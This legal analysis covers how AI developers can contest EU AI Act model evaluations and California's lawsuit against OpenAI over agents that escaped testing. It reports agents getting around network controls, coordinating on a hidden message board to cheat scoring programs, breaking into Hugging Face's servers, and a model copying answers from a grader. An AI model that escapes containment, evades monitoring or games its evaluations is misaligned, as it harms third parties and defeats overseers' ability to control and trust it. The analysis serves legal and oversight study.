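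According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's powers are designed to escalate in sequence, but the AI Act does not always require that order. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may test a model's compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient, but it may investigate systemic risk without requesting information first. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board.

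### The first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission could test an unreleased or restricted model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber that spring, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a spokesperson's statement that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began.

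Those powers began on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to talk informally with providers first, and may use formal powers where talks fall short. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them three days before that.

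In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent companies guidance on conducting outside evaluations. A provider could still defend a different method, but it would struggle to claim that it did not know what the Commission expected.

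The Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider because, as Mondaq explains, companies do not have to answer a simple request for certain AI systems. Model providers must answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, and the Commission can fine them for not answering or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Virkkunen said the companies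 had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen also said that investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation under Article 92, preliminary findings or a fine against any model provider, so nobody had yet tested the later steps.

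### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the July incidents fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because the models that escaped were still in internal testing.

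A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text of the rules. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and a model that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to that company.

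The Act's recitals give the Commission a better argument. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the exclusion, which covers models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model can also count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists an exception for purely internal processes, but only for models without systemic risk.

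Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release. According to Andrš, OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. If OpenAI used that model only for experiments, it seems to have a strong case for the research exclusion. If the model also wrote code for OpenAI's commercial products, the Commission could argue that research was not its sole purpose. A provider that wants to contest an evaluation of an unreleased model should raise the exclusion as soon as the Commission asks for access, because it concerns the law rather than the quality of a test.

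### Access on the Commission's terms

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants, the technical conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees. By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic cannot normally see how the company's models are built. The decision may also set a minimum connection speed, which would stop a provider from responding slowly to obstruct a test that needs thousands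 of runs.

In 2007, EU judges annulled an order to give an outside monitor access to Microsoft's staff and source code, because the Commission had no power to delegate its investigation in that way. Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts and request source code, so an AI provider could not rely on the same argument. It could still argue that the Commission had asked for too much, since the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A demand for the weights would be easier to challenge if the experts planned only to send the model questions.

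The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its tests, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, but leaves the provider without its own record of what the experts did.

### Objecting to the experts

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, from its scientific panel or through the EU's procurement procedures. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the same expert before.

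These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But a provider would have good reason to object to an expert who had just finished a project for its main competitor.

The provider may submit "reasoned observations" about an appointed expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This test is very demanding, and the Commission does not have to end the appointment even if the provider meets it. The regulation cites the wrong paragraph when it describes these observations, apparently through a drafting error, but its meaning is clear enough.

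### Objecting to the method before results exist

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to show the provider a test plan, invite comments on it or answer them. The access decision must state its purpose and reasons, but it need not say how many attempts the model will get at each software flaw.

A provider that objects to an evaluation's method has only partial ways to contest it. It can raise the objection in a structured dialogue, in which the AI Office may ask about its internal testing and safeguards, but the Office decides whether to hold one. The provider can also try to present its objection as one about the experts, who must be able to work accurately and objectively. This argument might succeed against an expert who planned to grade answers with untested software, but not against one who preferred to give the model ten attempts at a task instead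 of one, because competent evaluators disagree about that.

The third possibility is to challenge the access decision in court. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request for information from a cement maker because the Commission's reasons were too brief, vague and generic. An AI provider could win on the same ground if the Commission failed to explain what it was investigating. The judges would rule on the demand for access but would probably refuse to rule on the number of attempts before anyone had run the test.

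Making providers wait for a hearing is defensible, because a hearing on every test plan would cause delay and a provider that learned the details could prepare its model for them. But the Commission could disclose the procedure and keep the questions secret, which would expose mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

The AI Office has begun to consider a similar problem for evaluators who work inside AI companies. In its call for a January 2027 workshop, it asked how to resolve disputes over the scope of such evaluations, according to the European Commission. The call does not extend that question to the Commission's own tests. Until that changes, a provider should put its views on method in writing when it answers the first information request, which would make it harder for the Commission to say later that nobody had raised the problem.

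### Measures and commitments

The Commission can act on an evaluation without fining the provider. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even if no evaluation has raised such concern. A withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate", and EU judges would also require it to be proportionate.

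A provider that refuses this request can be fined too, but it gets a hearing first. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act borrows its procedural rights from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That article gives a company at least ten working days to respond before authorities impose a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The provider could therefore have less time to contest an urgent withdrawal than a fine.

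A provider can avoid a ruling by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer that disputes a test allowing ten attempts might agree to limit hacking features to vetted customers, without accepting the test result. Both sides save time, but other providers don't learn whether ten attempts was the right number. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

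In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. A single worrying test result might be enough to justify such an order.

A provider could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its legal basis, but those provisions cover the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly grants that power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only adds a faster procedure. The provider's argument looks serious, but no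 court has considered it.

### Replying to preliminary findings

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before imposing a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to respond. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons, and it may ignore late submissions.

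The reply may not exceed 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each. That allows more than 35,000 words, so the deadline will usually be the tighter constraint. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A provider can therefore put a full statistical reanalysis in an annex, but must make its argument in the main text.

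The provider cannot see the Commission's file until it has received the findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts who are not employed by the provider may read the whole file without redactions. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance, and they may not share what they read with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact documents even from them.

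These rules protect other companies' secrets, which may also be in the file. But they prevent the engineers who understand the model best from reading an unredacted transcript, leaving that to outsiders who may never have worked with the model. Three weeks is too short to hire outside technical experts and teach them how the model works, so a provider should do both before the findings arrive.

The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. If panel members ran the test, the provider and the Commission might disagree about whether the members' notes count as internal. Test transcripts and scoring programs look more like evidence than deliberation, and a provider could not respond properly to the findings without them.

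### A dispute over 200 software flaws

Suppose a provider has tested its model on 200 software flaws, with one attempt at each, and reported a success rate of 12%. In its safety framework, the provider has committed to stronger safeguards at 20%. The Commission doubts the result and runs its own test. The rest of this example uses invented dates but real time limits.

| Date in 2027 | What the Commission does | What the provider can do |
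|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Asks how the provider tested hacking ability | Defend its one-attempt method by the deadline, 1 February |
| 1 March | Finds the answer insufficient, orders access and appoints experts | Object to an expert, or sue over the access decision by 11 May |
| 15 March to 30 April | Has the experts run the test, with logging switched off | Nothing formal about the method |
| 14 June | Opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | Request the file and name its outside experts |
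| 5 July | Stops accepting replies, if it has set the minimum deadline | Submit up to 50 pages, or ask beforehand for more time |
| 4 October | Imposes a fine | Sue by 14 December |

The experts test the model on 200 secret flaws and allow ten attempts at each. The model succeeds on 46, or 23%. The Commission finds that the provider's test was not state of the art and that the provider failed to add the safeguards the risk required. The provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so it faces a maximum fine of €600 million.

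The provider's outside experts read the transcripts and find that the model copied the answer from the scoring program in nine of its 46 successes. Without those nine, the score is 37 out of 200, or 18.5%, which is below the provider's threshold. This is the provider's best objection, because anyone can check it and it changes the outcome. But the experts need access to the file to find the error. If the Commission took until 25 June to provide it, they would have only ten days left, and the provider should ask for an extension.

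The provider also argues that the test was too small. Even the uncorrected score of 23% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 29%, so the true rate could be below 20%, which weakens the second finding. The Commission could reply that a careful provider would add safeguards when the rate might well be above the threshold, but it would need to explain why the law requires that much caution.

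The provider's objection to ten attempts is the hardest to win, because the Commission can cite the Code of Practice's provision on matching a likely attacker. To win it, the provider would need evidence about real attackers, such as its records of banned accounts.

The first finding could still hold after all the corrections, because a score of 18.5% is well above the 12% that the provider reported, although differences between the two sets of flaws might explain part of the gap. The Commission could therefore drop the finding about safeguards, keep the one about testing and impose a smaller fine.

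### How far EU judges re-examine a test

A provider cannot take preliminary findings to court. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that the equivalent document in a competition case was only a preparatory step, which a company could challenge together with the final decision. The same reasoning would probably apply to an evaluation report. The provider would challenge the final decision in the General Court, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only.

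EU judges decide for themselves what the law means, so they would not defer to the Commission on whether the Act covers tests before release. They also check facts, such as whether the model copied nine answers. But for complex technical assessments, they look for a manifest error and do not replace the Commission's judgment with their own.

Even under this limited review, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Court of Justice said this in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, and the General Court applied the same approach to technical data in the Microsoft case. A judge might therefore accept ten attempts as a reasonable choice but reject a finding based on them because the experts had ignored signs of cheating or left out unfavourable runs.

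Courts compensate for their limited review by enforcing procedure strictly. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused after its expert group advised that a European instrument was equivalent. The Court of Justice found the refusal invalid, partly because the group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge and the university had no chance to put its case. An AI provider whose objection to an expert had failed could raise it again in court, and would have a better chance if the expert's inexperience had visibly affected the test.

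Judges can also appoint their own experts, although they rarely do. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the Court of Justice commissioned two expert reports on whether producers' similar prices proved collusion. It then annulled most of the Commission's findings because the similar prices had other plausible explanations. A court faced with conflicting accounts of an AI test could likewise have a neutral laboratory repeat the scoring.

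The most useful precedent for a provider is probably *Intel*. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, relying partly on a calculation of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates. Intel challenged the calculation customer by customer. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 after finding several errors. For one customer, the Commission had extended the result for a single quarter to a much longer period. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2024. Doubts about the Commission's calculation counted in Intel's favour, so the company did not have to prove that its own figures were right.

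The Commission may need less certainty to restrict a model than to punish its provider. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. The judges found that the EU institutions had enough scientific evidence to take precautions and had explained why they departed from the committee's advice. By the same reasoning, a score whose confidence interval spans the threshold might justify temporary safeguards but not a fine. Under the *Dyson* ruling, however, the Commission must still measure what the law specifies.

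Article 101 gives judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of what is appropriate. For example, if they accepted a finding about a provider's testing but rejected one about its safeguards, they could cut a €200 million fine to €80 million without sending the case back to the Commission. They seldom increase fines. They have much less power over a decision to withdraw a model, which they can annul but cannot replace with a milder restriction.

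A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision. The court can suspend it if the provider has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, but judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable. Intel waited 15 years for a final ruling on its fine. Even a much faster case would probably outlast the commercial life of the model in dispute.

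## Taking a dispute over testing practice to court

American courts usually examine a developer's testing only after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over cyberattacks by its AI agents, the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The best-known attack began during one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, so the case concerns both how much a company must test and how safely it must run its tests.

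### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had set fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

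The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The attack did not improve their scores. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it.

In court, what OpenAI knew and when matters more than how the agents got in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed some of the weaknesses, unknowingly wiped the message board and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI dates its discovery to an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, three days after Hugging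 Face publicly reported an intrusion. California alleges that OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, so the two sides may dispute even how OpenAI found out.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for six days in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

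The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry from their review. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not settle whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

### What California alleges

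The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. It does not allege negligence.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. A judge could decide that claim by comparing OpenAI's testing with the company's description of it, without determining the best testing practice.

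A public nuisance claim requires a broader judgment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, government bodies and ordinary people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI can answer that hacking tests have high social value because nobody can choose safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do. The state's best reply is that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a more secure environment.

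California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, used a test environment that agents could escape from, and monitored poorly. It also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

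OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. One alleged incident on 20 September could still hurt OpenAI badly, because it happened after the company had tightened its security and could hardly call an escape unforeseeable. An agent escaped during a training run, and OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

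OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

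California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of its misleading communications.

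A judge will probably decide the case without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Both sides' experts would therefore have to persuade one person, who can question them and must explain the decision.

### Negligence and industry custom

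Someone harmed by a careless test could sue for negligence instead. The plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff's harm.

Even Hugging Face might find this difficult. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI could argue that staff time spent responding to a break-in is the same kind of purely financial loss. Hugging Face would probably answer that the agents had interfered with its property.

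Causation can also defeat a claim about test methods. Suppose a developer tested a model by giving it one attempt at each software flaw, then released it, and a criminal used it to attack a hospital. The hospital would have to show that ten attempts at each flaw would probably have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have added a safeguard that stopped the attack. If the developer had released an equally capable model despite a more alarming result, a jury might conclude that a better test would not have prevented the attack.

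Judges and lawyers often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether omitting a precaution was negligent. The omission is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose continuous monitoring of a test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. Monitoring then prevents $4 million in expected harm, so a developer that omits it looks negligent. If it cuts the chance only to 4%, it prevents $1 million in expected harm, and omitting it looks reasonable. Much of the argument between experts will be about how far monitoring reduces the chance of an accident. California jury instructions ask what a reasonably careful person would have done and do not include the formula.

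OpenAI's remark about every major lab would be a familiar defence in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. The owner argued that tug companies did not customarily supply radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device. He treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but left the final decision to the court.

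OpenAI has some evidence of common practice. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on prompts to restrain them. This evidence shows that the problem is widespread, but not that the industry's precautions are good enough.

The court decided the tug case on the availability of a cheap radio, and OpenAI may already have had a similar safeguard. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It can reasonably argue that filters that make a model refuse would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. That argument is much weaker for monitoring, which can alert staff without changing what the model does. OpenAI would need evidence that monitoring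 was impractical at that scale or would have distorted the results.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody expected agents to organise themselves in this way. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive calling the attack "very weird and unprecedented". But in negligence law, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, but this is a limited defence because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

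### Standards and a company's own rules

A voluntary standard is also evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. If a developer ignored the International Network's guidance and never compared its grading software with human graders, a plaintiff could ask the developer's witnesses why. The developer could answer that the guidance did not suit its test. A standard carries less weight if the defendant's own industry wrote it to serve its own interests. A jury could not use any of the main standards to determine whether ten attempts were necessary. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, because in California it can create a presumption of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm.

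Courts treat a company's internal rules much as they treat outside standards. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of due care. A rule shows that the company thought a precaution was practical and worthwhile. But the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires, and if juries punished every broken rule, companies would have a reason to write weaker ones.

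That excuse is much less useful under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level.

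OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

The Midas Project's reading would only require a judge to read the framework and check whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI's reading would require both sides to have experts on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI itself had only indirect tests. A vague framework can therefore turn a simple question about whether a company kept its promise into a difficult scientific one. Judges often interpret ambiguous contracts against the party that wrote them, but the attorney general could not count on a judge doing the same with a safety framework, because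 it is not a contract.

### A developer without an audit

In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under California's SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the statute as reproduced by GovBuddy. A developer can use such an audit to show that it took care, but the plaintiff can still argue that it did not take enough.

An audit can also help the plaintiff. If the auditor warned that agents might escape and the developer did nothing, the report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The clause makes it relevant that an audit took place, whatever the result, and does not stop a plaintiff from using the findings.

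The law is less clear about a developer that had no audit. A plaintiff could argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the developer neglected an available precaution. The statute says it does not establish liability "solely" for failure to comply with a standard, which suggests that a court may still consider such a failure alongside other evidence. It gives no similar protection to a developer that never hired an auditor. The Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to specify that neither failing to comply with a standard nor failing to hire an auditor could by itself establish negligence, fault or liability, but the enacted text does not include that clause.

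The developer could reply that the same law expressly makes audits voluntary. If juries could treat the lack of an audit as a fault, companies would have to buy audits to defend themselves, as the association warned. The clause also mentions only audits that have taken place. And a court should not read much into the missing protection, because lawmakers may have had no time to consider it. The association asked for it on 25 August, five days before lawmakers passed the final text.

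The better reading is that a plaintiff may mention the lack of an audit, but that this should prove little on its own and the reason for it matters more. A jury could hold it against a developer that it cancelled an audit after disappointing early results, but a developer that could not find a qualified auditor has a good explanation. The plaintiff would also have to show that an audit would probably have found the problem. A California judge can exclude evidence that would mislead a jury more than help it, and might exclude evidence that there was no audit if the only audits available were superficial.

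None of this will help either side in the OpenAI case. SB 813 was not yet law when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so California had identified no standards under it.

Victims will find it harder to sue an auditor that did poor work. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that accountants who audit a company's finances generally owe a duty of care only to their client. Investors whom the auditor meant to influence can still sue over careless misstatements. The case concerned financial losses, so someone physically injured after a careless AI audit might have a better chance.

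### Getting an evaluation into evidence

Before a federal court considers an expert's opinion, the judge must decide whether the method behind it is reliable enough. The Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably.

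The table applies the factors to an auditor's hacking test with ten attempts at each flaw.

| Factor | What helps the auditor | What helps the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Another laboratory can run the same test on the same version of the model | The developer no longer has that version, or the auditor claims only that the model is "unsafe" |
| Error rate | The auditor measured both chance variation and grading mistakes | The auditor never checked the grading software |
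| Controls | A written protocol fixed the number of attempts in advance | The auditor raised the number after seeing the first results |
| Peer review | Independent specialists examined the method and data | Only the auditor's colleagues did |
| General acceptance | Specialists accept repeated attempts as a way to imitate a persistent attacker | Specialists disagree about how many attempts to allow |

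The error rate could cause an auditor the most trouble, because each extra attempt adds another chance of a grading mistake. Suppose the grading software wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time. With one attempt at each flaw, a model with no hacking ability would score about 2%. With ten attempts it would score about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), close to the 20% limit in the earlier examples. A confidence interval would not reveal this, since it measures only chance variation. The auditor would have to check the successes by hand or show that the software is wrong far less often. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same model would score about 1% with ten attempts.

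Publishing a paper in a peer-reviewed journal may take longer than a model stays on the market. But the Supreme Court did not make publication essential in *Daubert*, and a second team's review of the transcripts could serve the same purpose as peer review. An audit done before the dispute also has an advantage, because judges distrust research that experts carry out for a lawsuit.

The auditor should be careful about which parts of the method need general acceptance. Few specialists would deny that a patient attacker tries more than once, but many would dispute that ten attempts is the right number to test. If the auditor reports results for one, ten and 50 attempts, the judge can admit the method without choosing a number. The auditor must still connect the score to the opinion, because *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) allows judges to reject an expert whose conclusion goes too far beyond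 the data. A model's score on software flaws supports the opinion that it can write attack code, but an expert would need more evidence to say that the model caused a particular break-in.

California's suit against OpenAI is in state court, so the *Daubert* factors will not directly govern it. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges exclude expert opinion that is speculative or rests on unsuitable material. For new scientific techniques, they also apply *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires general acceptance rather than treating it as one factor among several. A new way of reading a model's internal state might fail that requirement even if a federal judge would admit it.

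California can avoid some of these fights by relying on logs and on OpenAI's own statements, which a court can generally admit against the company that made them. The METR and Redwood report is harder to use because it is hearsay if nobody testifies to its contents, so the state might have to call its authors as witnesses. California also generally can't use the security improvements OpenAI made after July to prove it was at fault in July. This rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

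A judge can admit an expert's opinion without deciding that it is correct. The expert who used one attempt and the expert who used ten might both testify, and the court would then have to choose between them or find a reasonable way to use both results.

### Neutral experts

Judges can also appoint an expert who works for neither side, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 or, in California, section 730 of the Evidence Code, but they seldom do. The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women claimed that implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show a link. Their report badly damaged the plaintiffs' cases.

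A panel could do something similar for an AI test, but two years would be a long time. The panel would work best on narrow questions, such as whether the grading software was accurate or whether OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the attack without hindsight.

A special master, usually called a referee in California's state courts, handles complicated parts of a case for the judge. A master with technical staff could read OpenAI's unredacted records, decide which ones the state's experts need, and protect trade secrets from competitors. The court can also compel witnesses to answer questions under oath. These powers could let the court learn much more than the METR and Redwood researchers could in six days under terms OpenAI had agreed to.

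Neutral experts may be hard to find because most specialists work for developers, audit them or hope to. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported. A judge could ask every candidate to disclose such ties, then appoint two or three people whose interests differ.

### What a court can order

If California wins, the judge will have to turn a finding about past testing into instructions for future tests. Attorney General Bonta wants an order that makes OpenAI develop and test its models safely. He took a similar approach in 2025 when pressing OpenAI over children's safety, telling the company what outcome the state wanted but not how to achieve it. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s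 safety* (2025).

An order as general as that can be unenforceable. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security programme. The order did not tell the laboratory what to do, so no court could fairly punish the laboratory for disobeying. The decision does not bind California's courts, but they also want injunctions to be clear. A better order would address a specific failure. After the alleged September episode, for example, the judge could require OpenAI to make a training run stop automatically when a monitor detects an escape. Anyone with the logs could check whether the company had complied.

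In 2026 the FTC demanded documents and testimony from AI companies, which could lead to settlements with more detailed terms. But even a detailed settlement can leave the choice of method to an auditor. A 2012 settlement required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. In one of these assessments, PricewaterhouseCoopers found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period ending in February 2017, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data.

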